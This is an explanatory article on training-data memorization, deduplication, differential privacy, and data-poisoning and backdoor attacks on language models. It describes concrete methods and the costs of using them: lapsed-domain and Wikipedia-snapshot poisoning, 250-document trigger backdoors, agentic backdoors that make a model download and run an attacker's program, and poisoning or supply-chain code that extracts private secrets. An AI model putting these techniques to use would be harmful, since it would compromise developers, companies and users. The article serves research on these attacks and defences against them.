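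To measure how often ordinary prediction can be mistaken for memorization, researchers gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When asked for only 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the older passages exactly, but the test's false-positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one newer passage that matched turned out not to be truly unseen.

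A 50-token match is therefore good evidence of memorization for ordinary prose, but a much shorter match is not. Cooper applies this point to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from fine-tuned models. That figure counted any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. Cooper accepts that the study also found memorized passages hundreds of words long.

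The comparison can also reveal memorization that sampling would never find. Using Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author, which gave a threshold of about p = 10⁻²¹ for the older book. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% would come out verbatim within 100,000 tries. At a thousand tries a second, a passage at the threshold would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to produce. An attacker who has the weights can search for probable continuations more efficiently, but still couldn't extract many of the passages.

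### One copy and 57,029 copies

The price list appeared on one page for one day. The WalkScore key that Truffle Security found in a single crawl appeared 57,029 times.

Mireshghallah and Li are probably right about the price list. One copy among trillions of tokens is unlikely to leave the wording in the weights, and the customer would also need a prompt close to the text that came before the prices. Even a correct answer could easily be a lucky guess. If the customer asks what discount a rival gets, and discounts run from 5% to 30% in steps of five, a random guess is right one time in six. Correct answers would suggest memorization only if the model were right more often about companies on the list than about similar companies that weren't.

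The key has far more copies than Hubble's most repeated items, which have 256 each, so a model trained on the unfiltered crawl would very probably memorize it. The code before the key is likely to be similar from site to site and would serve as the prompt. The model might still get the key wrong. Carlini and colleagues found passages that occurred thousands of times and still came out with small errors, and a single wrong character would make the key useless.

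A correct key would be strong evidence of memorization, even though it is probably shorter than 50 tokens. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings of 32 random hexadecimal characters, so a model would essentially never produce an unseen key by chance. Prose is more predictable, so a matching passage has to be longer to be strong evidence.

The "overrated" argument is wrong about whether a model would memorize the key but partly right about the harm, since anyone can copy this key from the websites. The worst case is a text that is repeated often inside a company but is secret outside it. Suppose the pump manufacturer pastes its discount table into 500 quotations and then fine-tunes a model on them. The table appears many times, late in training, and anyone with access to the model can try to extract it.

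### Deduplication

If repetition causes memorization, removing repeated text before training should reduce it. Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same web text with and without deduplication. One deduplicated version left out every 50-token string that occurred more than once. Of the passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, the model trained on that version memorized 1.2%, while the model trained without deduplication memorized 3.6%.

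The benefit lasted up to about 100 copies and disappeared for the most repeated passages. The researchers suspect that software searching hundreds of gigabytes misses some near-copies, and that a passage with many copies is more likely to have some left. The WalkScore key would be hard to filter out. It appears on thousands of pages that otherwise differ, so a program that compares whole pages would keep most of them. A program that looks for repeated strings of 50 tokens could miss the key if the code the pages share is shorter than that.

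Deduplication also misses facts that recur in different words. Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of the same biographies, and attackers could still recover personal details. When the attacker knew only the person's name and there were many versions, the larger model leaked more than one trained on exact copies. Removing duplicate emails from a fine-tuning set therefore won't prevent a model from revealing a discount that 20 salespeople have each described in their own words.

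### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one piece, and let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. To achieve this, the training software works out how each example would change the weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise. Patterns that many examples share survive the noise, while the contribution of a single example mostly disappears in it.

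Google trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one sequence to the training data can raise the probability of any result to at most about 7.4 times its previous value, plus δ. If a random key appears in only one sequence, the chance that the model outputs it is at most about one in nine billion.

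The team also ran the 50-token test on about a million training passages and found no memorization, even when it allowed small differences in wording. It found some memorization in every ordinary Gemma model it compared.

The protection made VaultGemma much less capable. It answered 11.2% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. The team says its overall performance is about that of non-private models from five years earlier.

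The guarantee also weakens with repetition, because VaultGemma's accounting treats each copy of a sequence as a separate piece of data. In differential privacy generally, the bound for a secret that appears in k sequences is e^(kε) instead of e^ε. With ε = 2 and ten copies, that factor is about 485 million, so the guarantee provides no useful bound for a key with 57,029 copies. The formal protection is strongest for a secret that appears once, which an ordinary model would seldom memorize anyway. A developer who wants the guarantee to cover repeated secrets has to remove the duplicates first.

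A company can apply differential privacy to fine-tuning alone, but this doesn't protect text that the model memorized earlier. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested how private fine-tuning affects accuracy. They fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on given topics and checked its claims against the originals. For AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7% of its claims were supported after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% under differential privacy at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for these topics, but it was for a larger set of science articles.

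GPT-J had scored 32.9% on the AI topics without fine-tuning, so training at ε = 8 brought no measurable gain. The privately trained models made false statements in place of the facts they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. An assistant fine-tuned in this way would be less likely to reveal a price that appears in one email, but more likely to invent one when an employee asks.

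## How poisoned web pages enter training data and how many it takes

One copy of the seal seller's wiki edit would do almost nothing to a model trained on it. Someone who wants to change a model through its training data has to get enough text into that data without access to the developer's systems. Researchers used to assume that this took a fixed share of the data, often 0.1%, which would be 10 billion tokens of hostile text in a training set of 10 trillion. Experiments published in October 2025 suggest that 250 documents can be enough for one simple kind of sabotage, and that the number needed hardly depends on the size of the training set.

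### Lapsed domains and well-timed edits

Anyone can put text on their own website, but a crawler may never visit it, and the developer may discard the page. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that remove much of this uncertainty, because the attacker knows in advance which addresses a dataset will include.

One attack works on datasets that, like CommonPool, consist of captions and links to images on other people's sites. Some site owners stop paying for their domain names, and whoever buys a lapsed domain can put any picture at the linked addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption.

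"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports the cost of buying the lapsed domains in ten datasets. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets are easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed, but COYO-700M was exposed on the day it came out. It had taken nearly a year to collect, and by then 0.1% of its images were on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

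To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In an offline test, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture, as intended, 60% of the time. They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none.

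The other attack involves editing a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and publishes complete snapshots instead. Snapshots of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but whatever is on a page when the snapshot software reaches it stays in that snapshot permanently. The software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the team could use the previous snapshot to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. About a third of the malicious edits that editors reverted had lasted more than an hour. From this, the team estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Estimates for the other languages it examined ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing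 and its bans on abusive accounts would reduce all of these numbers.

Neither route is fully closed. After the team's warning, the maintainers of six of the datasets added a fingerprint of each original image, so that a downloader can reject a changed file, but three large collections released later had none. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots. Carlini and colleagues suggested delaying the snapshots or randomising their order, but do not report that Wikimedia did either.

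The lapsed-domain attack is less useful against a language model trained on Common Crawl, because buying a domain doesn't change the copies already in the archive. Like any other website owner, the buyer can only hope that the next crawl visits the site, though a domain with a respectable history may pass a developer's filters more easily.

### Comments on other people's pages

Many websites let strangers add text to their pages through comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive, replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies, and ran the copies through the text extraction and filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set. The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

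P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final training set would therefore have to try about 250 / 0.0013, or 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting software. But that figure is for an attacker who picks pages blindly, and most of those attempts fail only because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tries only pages with comment sections needs about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300 pages.

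The real number could be much higher. The team posted nothing on live websites, so its estimate doesn't account for spam filters and moderators, which would remove some comments. The estimate is also based on only one set of training-data filters, and a commercial developer's may be stricter.

Whether poisoning works also depends on the kind of text. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed the effect of gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Advertisements were useless to an attacker because their content doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract from a page.

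### The experiment with 250 documents

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment of this kind at the time, in which the researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attacker could use such a backdoor to stop an assistant from answering questions about any document that contains the trigger. Each poisoned training document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

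The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computing. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, which made eight combinations of model size and training set. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

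To measure the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 openings of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(token | preceding text)).

A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. Gibberish scores far higher than prose. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

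With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack also worked at every size with 500 documents, but it failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was just as vulnerable. The models also learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, after similar numbers of poisoned documents.

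### Count and share

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. In the 260 billion tokens that the largest model read, that is 0.00016%. If an attacker instead needed a fixed share s of a training set of T tokens, the number of documents would be

N = s × T / 1,680,

which for s = 0.1% and T = 260 billion is about 155,000. The two assumptions move further apart as training sets grow:

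| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Not tested | 10 trillion | 0.000004% | 6 million |

The last row extrapolates to a training set 38 times larger than any in the experiment, which is roughly the minimum size that OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra. A larger training set offers some protection if the attacker must poison a fixed share of it, but if 250 documents are enough at any size, it gives the attacker more places to put them.

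An attack through Wikipedia looks very different when measured by the number of poisoned documents rather than by their share of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open model, according to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024). An attacker who could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia would have controlled nearly 0.3% of that data, well over the 0.1% used in most of the paper's attacks. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia is only 0.067% of the documents, so the same attack would reach about 0.004% of them. It would still alter hundreds of thousands of English Wikipedia articles, even though that share looks hopelessly small.

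One plausible reason the number of poisoned pages matters is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Billions of ordinary pages change the model's weights, but they don't show it the trigger followed by a sensible sentence, so they don't directly contradict what it learned from the poisoned pages. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean text they are trained on.

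To check the result, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved halfway through, this time with a different backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, though packing many of them into the same training step worked less well. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

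The finding is hard to reconcile with the Hubble experiments, in which a larger training set weakened memorization of text that appeared a fixed number of times. Model size may explain the difference. In the main series of Souly and colleagues, the larger models had the larger training sets, so their better learning could have hidden some dilution of the poisoned documents. The full training runs that changed only the amount of text did so over a fourfold range, which is too narrow to rule out a slow decline in the poison's effect. The figure of 250 poisoned documents is less certain for the models of many commercial developers, who train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

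Although the older study reported percentages, its results are also consistent with an attack's success depending on the absolute amount of poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so they could not tell whether the amount or the share mattered. Their gibberish attack clearly worked when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned (1 million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In the later experiment, 100 documents (168,000 tokens) failed and 250 (420,000 tokens) succeeded. The two studies used different documents and tests, but their thresholds are compatible.

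A share still matters for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when a fraction ε of its training tokens is corrupted. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. By this rule, 250 bad documents in 10 trillion tokens would do no noticeable harm to the model as a whole. Halder and colleagues didn't test backdoors, so their result doesn't conflict with the count. It takes a lot of text to make a model worse at everything, and apparently much less to teach it one response to a phrase it never otherwise sees.

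### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records has a smaller training set to protect, and count seems to matter there too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the size of the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned ones still largely determined whether the attack worked. The formula they fitted to the results is

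success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The team cautions that other formulas could fit the same data.

The researchers also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the German-switching backdoor. The backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's weights, made more difference than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 training examples, the backdoor needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

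Suppose the pump manufacturer fine-tunes an assistant on 100,000 old support tickets. A few dozen poisoned tickets might be enough, and nobody is going to read all 100,000 to find them. But a poisoned example pairs a trigger with a bad reply, so the attacker would have to control both the question and the answer. A hostile customer writes only the question and an employee writes the answer, so the likelier attackers are an insider, a contractor who prepares the data, or someone who can alter the records afterwards.

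### Whether a backdoor survives later training

After pretraining, a developer usually fine-tunes the model and then trains it on people's preferences between replies, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more probable. A backdoor planted through web pages affects users only if it survives both stages.

Souly and colleagues did not test their gibberish backdoor this way, but they did continue training the German-switching model on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the model on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. This test favoured the defender because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour,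 and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples to match.

Zhang and colleagues had already put poisoned models of up to 7 billion parameters through both kinds of later training. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its own prompt, and the third, which had no trigger, made it favour a product or a false fact. The fourth, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after the later training.

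Later training may remove mainly the behaviours it targets, which would explain the difference between the attacks. Developers give a model many examples of refusing harmful requests, but none of answering sensibly after a secret phrase. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. A backdoor for harmful replies, planted during fine-tuning, had a success rate above 90%, but clean DPO then disabled it in a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

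Even that kind of backdoor can survive safety training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes backdoors that resisted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers without removing it.

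The most worrying result on survival concerns agents, models that carry out actions on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, including poisoned documents that trained them to run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. They then trained the models to act as agents using only clean data, with a stage of reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

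The backdoor survived with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which can appear in ordinary work without any action by the attacker. When the researchers gave the largest agent 32 attempts at each request containing such a path, it issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, at 10.5% for the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary tasks did not reveal the backdoor.

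The wording of the poisoned documents had a large effect. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing a normal procedure, produced the 92.7%, while sample conversations that showed an assistant obeying the trigger produced only 3.2%. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out of training data, because ordinary prose stands out less than a fake chat.

But 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents at the length Hu and colleagues used. When they cut the number to 2,500 and kept the rare string as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts for only 1.4% of the requests. Those documents hold about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment. The low-dose figures are imprecise, because they come from single training runs and a dose 20 times higher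 did slightly worse. Even so, they suggest that a more complicated behaviour needs more poison, at least if it has to survive later training.

Some later papers, including *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), cite Souly and colleagues as having shown that backdoors survive later training. Souly and colleagues say in their paper that they did not show this. *Compositional Threat Analysis* correctly concludes that their 250-document result makes poisoning through the web more plausible, but doesn't prove that so few documents could make a leading model send private data to an attacker.

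### False claims without a trigger

Attackers can also poison training data to make a model state something false. This kind of poisoning needs no trigger and affects everyone who asks about the subject. Alber and colleagues tested it with medical misinformation in a *Nature Medicine* study, which the US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ PSNet, summarises in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They added false AI-written articles to The Pile, a popular open training set, and trained models on the result.

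Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, increased harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The attack took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, says standard medical benchmarks failed to distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. The hospital also describes how an attacker could hide such articles in a web page's invisible code, where a crawler might collect them without visitors noticing.

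The team's proposed defence checks a trained model's answers by comparing medical statements with a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The approach works only in subjects where someone has already compiled the facts.

It isn't clear how well planted opinions survive later training. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that praised one well-known company over its rival. When the planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the promoted company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. More of the effect remained in smaller models. Zhang and colleagues found that a consistent bias remained after later training in models of up to 7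 billion parameters, but they used 100 times as much poison.

The argument for counting documents is also weaker here. A false claim about vaccines competes with a huge number of pages that contradict it, so its effect probably depends on its share of the text about vaccines. A large share is easier to obtain on an obscure subject. If the web has only 40 pages comparing seals for a certain type of pump, a company selling seals can outnumber them with 50 comments that survive the filters. Those comments would look like ordinary opinions, with no odd phrase for a filter to find. The experiments used famous brands and medical topics, so they don't show how much 50 comments about seals would influence a model. Even so, a manufacturer of specialised parts has more reason to worry about this than a vaccine maker does.

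## Poisoning that makes a model reveal private data

Planted text can make a model leak more of other people's text from its training data, including records the attacker has never seen. An attacker can do this by adding examples to the training set that holds the private records, planting documents that the model trains on before those records, or tampering with the open model that a company downloads and fine-tunes.

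### Making a record stand out

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) began with membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a training set. The answer can itself be sensitive, for example if the training set consists of the records of patients in a medical trial.

To find out whether a record is in the training set, an attacker can add copies of it with a wrong label. If the genuine record is there, it has an unusually large effect on the model because its label conflicts with the copies. Correctly labelled copies wouldn't help, because the model would memorize the record whether or not the original was there. In one test, an image classifier was at least 99.98% sure that a photo showed a ship, whether or not it had trained on that photo. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies, its confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if it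 had trained on the genuine photo, and at most 2.4% if it hadn't. Confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the model had trained on the genuine photo.

In a test on 250 images, adding eight mislabelled copies of each image to the training data raised the share of training images that the attack identified from 7% to 59%, while it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the images outside the training set. Unremarkable images, which had been the hardest to identify, became far easier to identify.

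The team then tried to extract a secret from small versions of GPT-2. Into about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text, it inserted a 125-token passage followed by a random six-digit number, plus 64 copies of the passage followed by zeros. The attacker calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the million possible numbers, corrected for numbers such as 123456 to which any model gives a high probability, and guessed starting with the most probable. In the most successful version, the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230.

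That version also let the attacker choose the passage in front of the secret, which made a large difference. Tramèr and colleagues measured the leak in bits,

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(secret's place in the ranking),

so each extra bit halves the number of guesses. The planted zeros alone raised the average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, which means about 3.5 times fewer guesses. It reached 11.4 bits only when the secret also followed text that the model found hard to predict. An outsider could sometimes arrange this. If the training software joins each employee's messages together, a customer could send a salesperson a very odd email just before the salesperson writes down a price. The attacker must also know at least the last eight tokens before the secret and be able to read the model's probabilities, which many chat services don't reveal.

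### Later attacks on fine-tuning data

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to larger models. The attacker knows the form of a record, such as a sentence giving a named person's social security number, and plants decoys with wrong numbers. Software chooses tokens to add to the start of each decoy so that ordinary training on the decoy makes the wrong number less probable in the sentence without those tokens. This makes the true number easier to distinguish from similar numbers.

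The experiments used three Llama models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Without poisoning, none of the 100 target secrets had more than a 10% chance of being output. With poisoning, at least 98 of them had more than a 50% chance in every model. At 50%, an attacker who asks twice has a 75% chance of seeing the secret.

The conditions favoured the attacker, since the models trained on the data 20 times and the attacker could design the decoys on a similar model. The number of decoys also mattered. In a test on GPT-2, 100 decoys for one secret raised its probability to 0.44, but 50 raised it only to 0.09, and 500 or more worked less well than 100. An attacker who can't see the training run would have trouble finding the best number.

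Another attack requires no knowledge of a particular record. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from many contributors. The attacker is a contributor who submits ordinary examples, plus extra ones in which the prompt asks for a question on a topic and the response is one of the attacker's own questions. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including other contributors' questions.

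When 50 poisoned examples were added to about 5,000 clean ones, a model with 14 billion parameters reproduced 8.84% of other people's questions almost word for word, up from 2.38%. The best filter tested missed most of the poisoned examples. But 8.84% is at most about 450 questions, and the attacker would have to pick them out of some 40,000 outputs. They were also mathematics questions, which are much more predictable than a password.

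### Teaching a model to memorize secrets

A model trained on a company's emails would normally be unlikely to memorize a number that appears in them only once or twice. Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) found in *Teach LLMs to Phish* that documents planted before fine-tuning can make the model more likely to memorize it.

The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on up to 100 short invented texts, each ending in a made-up personal number. They then fine-tuned it on emails from the energy company Enron, in which they had inserted a 12-digit secret twice. Finally, they gave the model the text that came before the secret and counted a success only if it produced all 12 digits. They repeated each experiment at least 100 times with new secrets.

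With 50 planted texts made of random sentences, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time. It never succeeded without poisoning. The success rate was much higher when the attacker roughly knew the context in which the secret appeared. If the secret followed a short biography of a user, planting biographies of Alexander Hamilton raised the rate to about 40%, and it reached 80% under the most favourable conditions. Larger models were more vulnerable.

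Panda and colleagues think the planted texts teach the model to memorize numbers in a certain kind of context. In support of this, they found that the model produced the secret more often when they changed the name, job and other personal details in the final prompt, so it hadn't simply tied the digits to one exact string of words.

If an attacker plants documents on the web, their effect on the model must last until a company fine-tunes it. The researchers tested this by training the model on clean text for 10,000 steps between the planted texts and the secret. Extraction still succeeded about 30% of the time when they planted the texts a third of the way through pretraining, and almost 10% of the time when they planted them at the end. That is a long delay for a poisoning experiment, but the test didn't include the assistant training that a commercial model also goes through.

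The model's memory of the secret faded faster. Most of the experiments let the attacker query the model immediately after training on the secret, whereas an outsider has to wait for the finished model. The success rate was still high after 400 further steps on clean text, but fell to zero after 1,000. Small fine-tuning runs may end before the secret fades. If a company trains on 5,000 records in batches of 16, a full pass takes 313 steps, so every record is used within the last 313 steps of training.

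### Open models that store or return the data

An attacker who supplies the model doesn't need to plant anything in the training data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered the weights of pretrained models to create "data traps", units in the network that react to very few inputs. Let x be the list of numbers that represents an input. When x sets off a trap, one training step changes the trap's weights w and its bias b (a constant added to its input) by

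Δw = −ηgx and Δb = −ηg,

where η is the learning rate and g measures how strongly the trap's output affects the model's error. Dividing Δw by Δb gives x. The attacker knows the original values and can calculate both changes from the finished model. The attacker also makes g so large that the first update normally switches the trap off, which keeps later examples from overwriting x.

Feng and Tramèr fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to sort questions into categories. The traps captured whole questions almost perfectly, but the attacker had to read the finished model's weights to recover them. Using queries alone, they recovered complete inputs only from a small image classifier. The tampering also made the models less accurate, and Feng and Tramèr didn't test LoRA or chat models.

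Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, removed the need for the attacker to read the model's weights. Before releasing a model, the attacker trains it to respond to a special instruction by repeating a user request from its training data that starts with a given word. After a company fine-tunes the model on its own data, the same instruction makes it repeat requests from that data.

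The researchers fine-tuned four open models on sets of 5,000 examples. At best, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the requests word for word without knowing how any began. When the attacker knew the opening words, the figure reached 94.9%. Part of this leak doesn't depend on the backdoor. In one comparison, a model without the backdoor leaked 9.1% of the requests when asked in the same way, while the model with it leaked 39.6%.

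According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack works because fine-tuning software commonly trains the model by default to predict users' requests as well as the replies. A company that trains only on the replies should therefore be much less exposed. After drawing 2,000 outputs for each opening word, the attacker also has to sort real requests from invented ones.

Random strings such as API keys are harder to steal this way because they have no typical opening words. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tampered with the code that comes with a model rather than with its weights. While the company fine-tunes the model, the code looks for strings that resemble secrets, gives each one a number and makes the model memorize the pair. The attacker later asks the model for the secrets by number, and a check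 code in each answer shows whether it is genuine. The attack recovered more than 98% of the secrets exactly, even though the training computer had no outside connection.

That attack requires a company to run a stranger's code, which is fairly common. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, require users to run code supplied by the publisher.

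### Differential privacy against an active attacker

Differential privacy should stop the attacks that make a record stand out, because its limit on the effect of any one record holds even in a poisoned training set. Al Mamun and colleagues claim to have got round it. They score every candidate number by how sharply the model's error rises when they change its digits, and expect the true secret to score highest. These are their results for one secret in a poisoned GPT-2 model:

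| Noise added in training | ε | Model's error on new text | Secret's place among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | Top 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | Top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | Top 5 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | First |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | First |

The attack picked out the secret only when ε was infinite, which means the model had no differential privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the secret scored lower than the average decoy. The results do support a more modest criticism of differential privacy, that the models with a finite ε were very poor at predicting text.

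A tampered base model can remove the safety margin that developers count on when they use differential privacy. Developers often accept a large ε, such as 8, because they assume real leaks stay well below the theoretical limit. With ε = 8, the limit lets one record make a given result about 3,000 times more likely. Feng and Tramèr tampered with base models and built image classifiers that leaked nearly as much as the limit allows. The guarantee held, but a company that doesn't trust its base model needs a much smaller ε.

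### The risk to a company with its own records

If the pump manufacturer fine-tunes an open model on its support tickets and quotations, which contain the discounts, few of these attackers could reach the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that companies usually fine-tune on carefully selected private data, which an outsider can't easily add to. An outside attacker also can't question the assistant if only employees can use it. A rival who did extract a discount couldn't check whether it was correct.

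The company can also reduce the risk of tampering by taking its base model directly from a trusted source, as Furukawa and Oprea note. Wen and colleagues' *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), a different paper from Feng and Tramèr's of the same title, recommends that developers publish checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. A checksum exposes an altered copy of a well-known model but doesn't help if the original publisher is the attacker. The company would also have to check any model it merges with the base model. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a malicious model that draws out private data after a user merges it with others.

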